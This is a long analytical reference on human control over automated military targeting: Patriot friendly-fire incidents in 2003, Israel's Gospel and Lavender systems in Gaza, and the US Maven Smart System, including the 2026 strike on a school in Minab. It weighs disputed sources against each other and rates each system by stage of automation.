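Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Army commanders told Riggs that the first interception had protected 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters at a base in Kuwait. Even if that estimate is too high, one missile that got through could have killed far more people than the two mistaken shots did.

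The missiles flew at up to three times the speed of sound, or roughly one kilometre per second. A ten-second check would have let a missile come about ten kilometres closer. The coalition also wanted to hit missiles at high altitude in case they carried chemical warheads, so a later interception could have been dangerous even if it succeeded.

After White's death, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles, because there is often too little time to ask. Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles at defended areas, so we can't tell from the war how many people would have died because of a delay in getting permission.

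Delaying the shot at the Tornado would probably have done much less harm. The supposed missile threatened the battery rather than thousands of troops, and the inquiry doubted that the criteria reflected Iraq's weapons. A sensible compromise might therefore be to let Patriot fire automatically at ballistic missiles but require explicit approval for everything else.

But this would not have saved White, because the system had classified the track as a ballistic missile. If the level of automation depends on the type of target, the software's classification determines how much control the crew has. A mistake in analysis, the second stage, can then remove the human approval meant to catch it. Hawley himself supports near-autonomous operation against large missile attacks, where operators checking each target could be overwhelmed. However, it is difficult to know early enough that such an attack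 is real.

### What has changed since 2003

The Army changed both the equipment and the training. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. It serves the same purpose as leaving the launchers on standby, without the drawbacks. With Weapon Safe on, Patriot operates at level 5 at most. Crews also train with incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the computer's classification.

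The Army also tested a larger team at the battalion command post, modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, which would make the firing decision instead of two people in a truck. More people can bring more information, but officers in such a centre on the cruiser Vincennes still passed on a false report that any of them could have checked.

The results were mixed. When the Army tested new software and the larger team a few years after the war, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often. After a later test, the Pentagon's testing director concluded that operating Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when crews faced situations they had not trained for. Training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved to other jobs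 before they became really proficient. The Air Force still had to authorise every Patriot shot.

More recent incidents show that friendly fire remains a problem in air defence, but they do not show whether Patriot itself has improved. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that Navy investigators partly blamed rushed training and failed equipment when a Navy ship shot down an American jet. In March 2026, during fighting with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es, and all six crew members survived. *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* (Ryan) reports that Central Command said at the time that the cause was under investigation, but the article does not name the weapon. Kuwait was under attack from aircraft, missiles and drones at once, the mixture that the Defense Science Board had expected to make Patriot's job harder than it was in 2003.

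### Stage profiles

The Patriot ratings are this reference's own and describe the batteries as they operated in 2003. The THAAD ratings come from the 2007 paper on human-robot teaming, which rates the decision stage "high" but gives no level number. Under the cut-offs used here, that stage would be moderate, at level 5 or below, because a person has to order the launch. The paper's rating seems to refer to how much of the choosing the machine does before that order.

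| Stage | Patriot, 2003 | THAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition (sensing) | Moderate: the radar searched and tracked by itself, and friendly aircraft stayed on the screen | Relatively high |
| Information analysis (assessment) | High: the computer identified the type of object and predicted where missiles would land | Relatively high |
| Decision selection (decision) | Moderate: level 5 in semi-automatic mode, level 6 in automatic mode with launchers ready | Relatively high; level 5 at most under the cut-offs used here |
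| Action implementation (weapon release) | Moderate: the system launched and guided the missile, and the crew could abort it in flight | Low: a person controls the execution |

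## Israeli target-generation systems in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers describe reviews of about 20 seconds for each name in the Gaza war before the air force bombed suspected militants, who were usually at home with their families. That is nearly as short as the time available to the Patriot crews, who believed a missile was coming at them. The Israeli reviews were rushed because the demand for targets exceeded what analysts could find by hand.

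The war followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, in which militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel and abducted about 250. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, according to Ben Daniel's *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about the targeting software comes from anonymous officers who spoke to journalists and from the Israeli military, which disputes the officers' account.

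### Three tools

*'A mass assassination factory'* (2023), published in the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine, described the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which recommends buildings to bomb. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), from the same magazine, described the Lavender system, which marks people, and a tracking tool called "Where's Daddy?". The AI Incident Database has a copy of most of the Lavender report. The table follows the officers' account.

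| Tool | Takes in | Puts out | Who reviews the output | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Gospel | Large amounts of intelligence from many sources | Buildings to attack, including suspected militants' homes | An intelligence officer, briefly | Analysis and decision |
| Lavender | Surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents | A score from 1 to 100 for how likely each person is to be a militant | An intelligence officer, for about 20 seconds | Analysis; decision once the score makes someone a target |
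| Where's Daddy? | Marked names and tracking data | An alert when a marked person enters the family home | A targeting officer, who marks the house for bombing | Acquisition |

The Gospel mainly sped up target generation. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that Israel had sometimes produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the machine produced 100 a day during the 2021 operation. In the first 35 days of the new war, the military attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day, compared with roughly 100 to 120 a day in 2014. These figures don't show how many of the targets the Gospel suggested.

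Lavender starts from people Israel already considers militants and looks for others who resemble them. Woodcock and Rehak (2026) identify the method as positive-unlabeled learning in *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“*, an interview with a lawyer and a computer scientist who have studied Lavender. The training data for this method contain known members of a group and many people whose status is unknown, but no confirmed non-members. Someone then sets a score threshold, and everyone above it becomes a potential target.

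Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked civilians whose data resembled that of militants, including police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared an operative's name. One source who had worked with the data team said that the training data counted employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry as operatives. If so, the system learned to classify people with similar data as operatives too.

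Where's Daddy? has a different weakness, because it locates a person through signals that may come from somebody else. In the documentary NAZA, a soldier recalls a man who went out and left his phone in the flat with his two daughters. The military bombed the flat, killing both girls, according to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026).

### What the officers claimed

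In earlier wars, the Israeli army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer first had to gather evidence of the man's rank, find his address and establish when he was there. After 7 October, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target for such strikes, so the list grew from a few dozen people to tens of thousands.

Abraham reports that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had chosen a name.

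Abraham spoke to six intelligence officers, but not all of them supported every claim.

| Claim | Who made it | The military's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four of the six | No such kill list exists |
| About 10% of the names were wrong | Several sources, citing the internal check | Staff verify the data; no error rate given |
| A review took about 20 seconds | B., a senior officer | An analyst must examine each target independently |
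| The reviewer checked only that the voice was male | B. and other sources | A second intelligence officer must also approve |
| Officers lowered the threshold when targets ran short | B. | The tools do not select targets |
| A strike on a junior militant could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians | Two sources, one for each figure | Officers assess each strike individually |

The voice check could reveal a mistake only when the marked person was a woman, because the armed wings have no women in their ranks. B. said the most common error happened when a militant's phone was with his son, his older brother or a stranger. For wrongly marked men, the reviewer's b, the share of invalid items approved, would have been 1.

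The two best-known figures for Lavender, 37,000 names and 90% accuracy, are hard to reconcile. Together they imply that it correctly identified 33,300 militants, but +972 Magazine reports that Israel estimated Hamas's membership at about 30,000. Islamic Jihad members might account for some of the difference, but Lavender would still have had to find nearly every militant in Gaza. More probably, the 90% figure came from a stricter threshold than the one that produced 37,000 names, or from a looser definition of a militant. B. said that 37,000 was the peak and that the number changed with the definition. The usual estimate of 3,700 people wrongly marked may therefore be too low. Nobody has published how many of those people the army killed.

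The sources also disagree on the timing. One, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two of the war. But the army supposedly approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists around the end of that period, and another source said officers began tracking everyone on them a few weeks later. If E. is right, the most alarming procedure may have applied to far fewer strikes than the headline figures suggest.

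### What the military says

In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024, updated in October 2026), the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) describe the Gospel and Lavender as aids for analysts. The Gospel suggests physical objects for further research. The IDF says Lavender is a database that links existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and that an entry in it is not enough to make anyone a target. By its account, an analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after hearing from other specialists. The document does not mention Where's Daddy?

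According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Israel has likened Lavender to a glorified spreadsheet. Whether the system is "a database" matters less than it seems, because a spreadsheet with a score for each person would be enough to do what the officers describe, provided that the army bombed the people with the highest scores.

The IDF went further in its reply to the Guardian, denying that it uses any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained. In it, the head of the data science centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, explained how a system rated Palestinians by their similarity to known militants, and how his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. The system he described was used in 2021 and he didn't call it Lavender, but he said openly that the army had used software of this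 kind.

The military has also changed how it describes the Gospel. In November 2023, its spokesperson said the system used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". The military later said the system only points analysts towards objects worth examining. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two sides, finds that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

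Other parts of the denial are compatible with the officers' story. Ynet's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* reports the IDF's statement of October 2026 that AI has never "independently selected targets". Abraham's sources did not claim that it had, since a person approved every name. Much of the military's account also describes what its binding directives require, while the officers describe what they did, which may have been less careful.

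### Which facts would settle it

The computer logs would be the best evidence, because they could show how long analysts spent on each name and whether they opened the underlying intelligence. B.'s account would be right if analysts typically spent 20 seconds and opened no files, and wrong if they typically spent an hour comparing sources.

Records of rejected targets would be nearly as useful if they gave the reasons. If a tenth of the names were wrong, careful analysts should have rejected about a tenth of the list because the person was not a militant. The rejections reported in Ynet's *IDF: Hundreds of Gaza targets rejected to protect civilians and hostages* suggest that somebody weighed the harm to bystanders in some cases, but not that anyone caught a mistaken identity.

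The order that approved Lavender's lists, if it exists, would show whether the army relaxed its own directive. The results of the sample check would show which threshold and which definition of a militant the 90% figure was based on. Records made after the strikes may be less helpful because they may count errors as successes. According to a summary by TRT Haber, Turkey's state broadcaster, Ben Daniel argues that the army recorded as a terrorist everyone whom the software had marked and a strike had killed.

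Without these records, it matters what the witnesses were in a position to know. The IDF objects that the people interviewed in NAZA mostly knew the early intelligence work, not the later planning and approval of strikes. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* makes the same objection, but also reports the Guardian's reply that some witnesses took part in final authorisation. The objection somewhat weakens claims about how many civilians a commander would accept, but it does very little to weaken claims about Lavender, because checking names is early intelligence work and intelligence officers would know how they did it.

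However, NAZA's 24 witnesses should not be counted as 24 confirmations of Abraham's earlier report. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* notes that they discuss different subjects and that the film offers no independent verification. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* reports that the film-makers say they checked testimony against classified documents. The officers' account of Lavender seems more likely than not to be broadly right for the first weeks of the war, because it fits the lecture and the pace of the bombing, but the 20-second figure comes from one man's description of his own work.

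### The choices people made

The software did not create the demand for targets. Ben Daniel, citing the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, writes that about two days into the war the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. When Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, the chief of staff said the army did not have that many approved targets, and Netanyahu told him to bring down buildings anyway.

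Officers who used the tools were also under pressure to produce targets. B. said that superiors shouted at his team for more, and that on days without enough high-scoring names the team attacked people with lower scores. A member of the unit that ran the Gospel said its staff felt judged by how many targets they produced. Another officer added about 1,200 names to the tracking system because the number of attacks had fallen. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone of his rank to have made alone.

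People also set the permitted civilian harm. According to Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*, the New York Times reported that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October changed the rules to allow strikes that risked up to 20 civilians. Firstpost's summary of the same investigation adds that the military removed a daily limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger, and tightened the rules again from November. For comparison, Abraham quotes Peter Gersten, a US general in the campaign against Islamic State, who told a US defence magazine in 2021 that the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero. Gersten needed special permission for a strike he expected to kill 15 civilians.

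In its response to the New York Times, the IDF says instead that these thresholds determine how senior an officer must be to approve a strike, and that the officer must still judge whether the expected harm is excessive. The Cipher Brief defends such thresholds as a protection for civilians, because riskier strikes go to a higher commander. If a mid-ranking officer may approve strikes with an expected toll of up to 20, whether the rule limits his authority or gives him blanket permission depends on whether he refuses any of them.

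### A policy and a machine's authority

Two episodes in the officers' accounts support the view that commanders were in charge, because in both cases people changed the number of strikes without changing the software. B. recalled that when the limit fell from 15 civilians to five, his team found it much harder to attack, because a whole family at home would exceed it. The attacks became easier again when commanders raised the limit. E. said the bombing of junior militants stopped because the army wanted to save its bombs.

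A speed camera determines which drivers receive a fine, but the council sets the speed limit and can switch the camera off, so the council has authority over traffic policy. Lavender likewise had no aim of its own and no power to order a strike. The people who chose to bomb junior militants at home, accepted a known error rate and set the limit on civilian deaths had effective authority over the campaign, and the software let them carry it out at scale.

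A Lavender score lacks the plain meaning of a speed limit in kilometres an hour, because it depends on patterns in the data that the commander may never have seen. From the sample check, the army knew roughly how many names were wrong at one threshold. Once officers lowered the threshold, that figure no longer applied, and they were attacking people without knowing how often the software was wrong.

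For an individual man, the outcome then followed the score. A lower score would have kept him off the list, and nothing the reviewer did in 20 seconds would have made the same difference. No commander had judged whether he was a militant either. The machine had effective authority over that question in the narrow sense that the result followed its output. It had this authority because people had decided in advance not to answer the question themselves, and they remain responsible for the result.

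Some officers defended the arrangement. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another source thought only senior commanders were worth an officer's time. B. would have a good point if the software made fewer mistakes than grieving analysts, but Abraham gives no error rate for people working by hand. The argument about time is weaker. If each of the 37,000 names took half an hour, 200 people working ten hours a day could check them all in about nine days. Half an hour is too little for a full investigation, but enough to find some of the phones that had changed hands.

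### Legal analyses and official findings

The IDF argues that an army may lawfully attack members of an organised armed group even when they are not fighting. A., one of the officers who criticised the policy, also accepted this. The army must still distinguish militants from civilians, take feasible precautions, and refrain from a strike if the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

The British defence think tank RUSI's commentary *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that other intelligence should corroborate a model's identification unless the model rates it as nearly certain, and preferably even then, and that the analyst and commander should understand how the model reached its result. A score and a voice check would fall well short of that standard. Woodcock and Rehak conclude that using such software leads to systematic violations of international law. *Genocide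 by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) quotes a finding that four Israeli digital tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, which raises the same questions about distinction and precautions. The criticism of Lavender would be much weaker if analysts had investigated each name as the IDF describes.

Ben Daniel's objection would still hold in that case. The law on proportionality applies to each attack separately, so a thousand strikes could each be proportionate and together kill thousands of civilians. The military reportedly removed the daily limit, which had applied to the total across strikes.

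In April 2024, UN experts criticised the "purported" use of AI, leaving open whether the reports were true. TRT World reports that a UN commission concluded in September 2025 that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. Israel rejects the finding, which concerns the conduct of the war as a whole and does not establish how analysts used Lavender. The IDF says it has reviewed hundreds of incidents. TRT Haber, summarising Ben Daniel, reports that about 150 cases had been examined by August 2026 and that no senior officer had stood trial.

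### Stage profiles

These ratings are this reference's own, made by applying the usual cut-offs to each account of the early part of the war. The ratings for the decision stage differ by three levels. Level 4 means that the software proposed the target. It does not measure how seriously anyone considered the proposal, so the rating would be the same whether the reviewer took 20 seconds or two hours.

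| Stage | The officers' account | The military's account |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition (sensing) | High: software monitored most of the population and passed on only people above the threshold | Moderate: software gathered and linked intelligence, and analysts consulted the sources |
| Information analysis (assessment) | High: the score identified a person as a militant | Low for Lavender, which organised data; moderate for the Gospel, which suggested objects to research |
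| Decision selection (decision) | Moderate, level 4: software proposed each target and an officer approved it | Low, level 1: analysts identified targets and commanders decided on strikes |
| Action implementation (weapon release) | Low: aircrews carried out the strikes | Low: aircrews carried out the strikes, with onboard computers calculating the release point for unguided bombs |

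## The Maven Smart System from Somalia to Iran

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Israel had averaged about 430 targets a day in the first weeks of the Gaza war. US planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that puts intelligence from many sources on one map, proposes targets and suggests weapons to attack them. One of the targets on the first day was a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, where more than 150 people died.

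Maven began in 2017 as a tool that picked out people and vehicles in drone video. Its developers have since added functions at every later stage of automation, while the military says commanders still make the final decision to strike.

### From drone video to target lists

The Pentagon launched Project Maven partly out of concern about China's military technology. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, says in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that its backers hoped AI would speed up warfare, make strikes more accurate and protect civilians. Google was an early partner but pulled out in 2018, after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter. Palantir then took over and built the Maven Smart System, the map officers see on their screens. Other companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, supplied the algorithms.

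The early algorithms recognised very little. Unlike experienced drone screeners, they couldn't tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket. The project had wanted software that could distinguish men, women and children, but at one point Microsoft settled for two classes, people and vehicles. As Manson points out, the label "person" doesn't show whether someone is a lawful target.

Even this simple tool could affect who died. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-recording group Airwars, draws on Manson's book to describe a case from October 2019. US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha, and most of their sensors were aimed at the compound. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and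 a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He says they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim.

The software detected the vehicle, but the detection did not show who was inside. The commander had to judge that and had the authority to hold fire. If the software had missed the vehicle too, the commander would not have had that decision to make.

Maven moved into the later stages during army exercises. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which software scanned satellite images, picked out an old tank and prompted soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps to confirm it as a target. When they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Sending the message was at level 5 because the software acted as soon as people approved, but the launch was a separate step.

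After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, US staff used Maven to look for Russian equipment. They passed the results to Ukraine as "points of interest" rather than "targets", because the United States did not want to count as a direct participant in the war. In one case, Ukrainian forces hit a suspected missile launcher 18 minutes after hearing about it. The same detection can therefore be analysis or a target, depending on how its recipients use it.

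ABC 17 News reports that by March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, was demonstrating how Maven identifies potential targets and moves them into a workflow for military leaders to consider. He said this work had previously taken eight or nine separate systems. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* adds that Maven finds nearby weapons that could carry out a strike, relays the orders and helps assess the damage.

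| Function | Reported in use | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Marks people and vehicles in drone video | December 2017, in Iraq, Syria and Somalia | Acquisition, with a little analysis |
| Picks a target out of satellite images and asks soldiers to confirm it | 2020, in an exercise | Analysis and decision |
| Sends a confirmed target to a launcher | 2020, in an exercise | Action |
| Helps find Russian equipment for Ukraine | 2022 | Acquisition and analysis |
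| Combines many sources on one map and marks objects as friendly or hostile | 2026 | Acquisition and analysis |
| Puts potential targets into a workflow for approval | 2026 | Decision |
| Suggests a weapon for each target | 2026 | Decision |
| Helps assess the damage after a strike | 2026 | Acquisition and analysis, applied to the effects |

The dates show when each function was reportedly in use, so some functions listed under 2026 may be several years older. Maven has also gained far more users. The US military had more than 25,000 accounts by the end of March 2026, and in October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

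### Civilian harm in Somalia

Somalia was one of the first places where US forces used Maven. Its developers had trained the algorithms on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country, and in December 2017 the software arrived at Baledogle, an airbase that US special forces used. Colin Carroll, who led its integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan.

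In November 2026, Shabibi compared Maven's arrival in Somalia with the record of civilian harm from US strikes there. Shabibi reports that harm increased and finds no evidence that Maven reduced it. The news site The Intercept published the study under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

The military still keeps secret how many strikes Maven aided, so outside researchers can't compare strikes that used it with strikes that didn't. They can only compare the periods before and after Maven arrived, and other things changed at about the same time. The Intercept (2020) reports that in March 2017 President Donald Trump declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed an earlier requirement of near certainty before a strike. The change came nine months before Maven reached Baledogle and could have increased civilian deaths even without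 Maven.

The number of strikes was also rising. According to the Mail & Guardian, Amnesty International counted 14 US strikes in Somalia in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018. The largest increase came before Maven was introduced. The count rose by about a third from 2017 to 2018, so total harm would have risen by about a third even if each strike had been no more dangerous. Measuring harm per strike would correct for the increase in strikes, but not for the looser rules. To separate the effect of the rules from that of the software, a researcher would have to start the comparison in April 2017, which leaves only about eight months of strikes under the new rules and without Maven.

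The deaths are disputed. Airwars grades each report of harm, and it rated one from 2017, in which two men reportedly died, as "Fair". This grade requires two or more credible sources and a likely or confirmed military action nearby (Airwars, 2017). The grade "Confirmed" requires the force responsible to accept that it harmed civilians. US Africa Command accepted this for a 2018 strike, but only after a year of denials (Airwars, 2018). Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, citing the Guardian, reports that the command acknowledges six civilian deaths in Somalia over all its years of operations, while Airwars estimates up to 170.

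Africa Command told Amnesty in 2019 that Amnesty's findings did not appear likely because they contradicted US intelligence. That reply concerned earlier strikes and doesn't address Maven. Given the later admission, it is also weak evidence that civilians were unharmed.

The study's cautious claim that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm is much better supported than the idea that Maven caused the increase. A list of the strikes Maven aided would help test both, but the Pentagon may not have one for every campaign. Tech Policy Press reports that the Pentagon, asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that had reportedly used AI and killed civilians, said it could not determine whether AI was involved. Without such records, the military cannot show that Maven protects civilians, which was one of the original reasons for building it.

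### Fewer people and less time per target

The main independent study of Maven's effect on staff work is *Building the Tech Coalition* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It describes how the 18th Airborne Corps and several companies developed the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that the study describes targeting without Maven as manual and inefficient. Staff collect and process data, ask for permission, match munitions to the target and grant permission. Maven now helps with nearly all of these steps, but a person still has to grant permission.

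In exercises, the corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which employed more than 2,000 people and had a reputation as the most efficient in US military history. Exercises can measure how quickly a small team gets from an image to an order, but they are much less useful for estimating how often the team would hit the wrong building in combat.

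According to the study, the goal is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. One person would have 3.6 seconds for each, and a team of 20 would have 72 seconds. Many of these decisions may be minor, such as which drone to move, and need no more time than that, but deciding whether a building is still a barracks takes longer.

Saving time does not always reduce checking. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance says that passing on targeting data took 12 hours in 2020 and now takes less than a minute. Nobody was examining the target while a message waited in a queue, so sending it faster does not reduce scrutiny and may even leave more time for it. Preparing a list of proposed targets is different, because it includes assessing how each one serves the aims of the operation. Staff used to spend hours on this work, but before the attack on Iran, much of it took several minutes.

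Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, gave more dramatic figures. He said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion took 50 to 100 people six months, while in the war with Iran one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 52 to 104 hours of work per target in 2003 and 2.4 minutes in 2026. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and his comparison presumably leaves out the years analysts had already spent building the database of Iranian sites. If so, the person spent the 2.4 minutes selecting and arranging old information, with little time to check whether it was still true.

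### Processed, proposed and struck

Published figures for Maven measure different things, though several of them are about 1,000. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson says that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards. Earlier military AI performed one narrow task, such as spotting vehicles in video. A speaker on PBS explains that language models can combine satellite images, social media and intercepted messages, and recommend what to attack.

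CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what had been possible before. Al-Monitor (2026), citing CSIS, says the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. Bloomberg's investigation, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), reports that Maven has more than 150 data inputs.

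| What the figure counts | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Data feeds into Maven | More than 150, or more than 179 | Los Angeles Times; GZERO Media |
| Targets Maven could process per day before language models | About 1,000 | GZERO Media |
| Targets Maven could process per day with language models | 5,000 | GZERO Media |
| Targets Maven proposed for attack on Iran | Not reported | – |
| Targets struck in the first 24 hours | More than 1,000 | CSIS; Los Angeles Times |
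| Targets struck per day after three weeks | 300 to 500 | Al-Monitor |
| Targets struck by the 32nd day | 11,000 | Democracy Now! |

The share of Maven's proposed targets that people rejected can't be calculated from the 1,000 strikes and the 5,000 processed targets. The system can process 5,000 targets in a day, but that is not the number it processed on 28 February, and "processing" may mean anything from updating a location to recommending an attack. Some accounts also make the strike count less clear. Just Security, for example, writes that the United States "selected" more than 1,000 targets on the first day, while the other sources say it struck them. The most useful information for judging the reviewers would be the number of targets that Maven proposed, the number that people refused, and their reasons.

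Manson adds that the 1,000 strikes were not due only to AI. The US military plans for possible wars years in advance, so many of the first day's targets would already have been on file. The increase to 5,000 targets a day matters more later, when a force has used up its prepared list. At ten minutes per target, reviewing 1,000 a day takes 17 people working ten-hour shifts, and reviewing 5,000 takes 83.

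The best-known figures for recognition accuracy are older, and the algorithms have probably improved since. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps managed 84%. Much of Maven's training data showed deserts, and it did worse in other terrain. These tests measure only whether the software can name what is in a picture. A system could correctly identify a building in Iran and still fail to detect that it had become a school.

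### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab on 28 February. Bloomberg's investigation put the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. The New York Times reported 175 dead, mostly children and staff, according to TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'*. Iran has said that 168 children aged seven to twelve died. By any of these counts, the strike was among the worst American targeting errors in decades.

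The missiles seem to have hit their intended target, but the intelligence about what stood there was wrong. The land had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main US military database still listed it that way. But according to commercial satellite images, by 2017 walls separated the school from the base and the two had separate entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

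One US analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database used for targeting, so nobody choosing targets saw the information. The New York Times reported in March that officers at US Central Command had generated the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites another New York Times finding, that targeting staff had relied on satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, because a picture taken seven years before the strike would date from about 2019, after the walls and the football pitch had appeared. Either the images were older than reported, or they showed the changes and nobody recognised a school. Newer pictures could fix the first problem, a failure of acquisition,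 but might not have been enough to fix the second, a failure of analysis.

Either way, people made the first mistakes, years before the war and at the earliest stages. The old entry gave everyone who came later a hostile label to start from, much as the standing order on USS Vincennes labelled every aircraft from Iran an assumed enemy. A staff working without AI, at level 1, could also have struck the school if it had trusted the same entry.

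The officials who spoke to Bloomberg described several smaller failures that added up. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming first attack, which left less time to finalise targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the units that work to prevent civilian harm by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people across several teams. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No member of these units reviewed the Minab site, although such reviews had become routine. The one remaining specialist would have had 36 seconds per target to check 1,000 targets in a ten-hour day.

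The officials could not say whether a review would have saved the school. It might well have, because these teams map the civilian surroundings of a target and the school operated openly.

Just Security has since noted more troubling reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. If the reports are true, the information did reach people with the power to act on it, and much of the blame shifts from the databases to the commanders. The Pentagon has not released the full findings of its investigation, which might resolve this.

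### Maven's part in the strike

In March, Craig Jones, a political geographer at Newcastle University, told The Times that nobody could yet rule out that AI had failed to recognise the school and classified it as a military target. This now looks less likely to be the main cause, because the site had already carried a military label for years.

The investigation's officials gave a different account of Maven's role. They said staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and it emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. The officials did not make clear whether software or people moved it up the list. Central Command gave high priority to the Revolutionary Guard's naval forces, so a ranking that followed the command's priorities would have favoured any site labelled as theirs. In that case, the ranking may have worked as intended but used wrong information.

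The officials also said that some people at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Relying on the software in this way is an error of omission. In the experiments, the aid had an alarm that could fail. The Minab case may be worse, because people may have been waiting for a warning that the software was not designed to give.

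According to the Los Angeles Times, a Palantir spokesperson denied that the company was responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in it, and said there was no evidence that the software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government had primary responsibility for the data, but added that users often form their own ideas of what such a tool does. Palantir's defence may be contractually correct, but it doesn't help an officer decide what to check when a target appears on the screen.

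After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. According to someone familiar with the work, these functions have already caught some anomalies. They are useful because a computer can compare the date of an image with the date of a database entry far faster than a person can. But they would not have found the analyst's 2019 note unless someone had also connected the system that held it.

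Maven could also have contributed without making an error. If software cuts the preparation of a target list from hours to minutes, commanders can plan a larger attack in the same number of days, and each target on the list gets less attention. People made that choice, but without the software, a staff of the same size could hardly have prepared so many targets so quickly and might have had to leave the less important ones for later.

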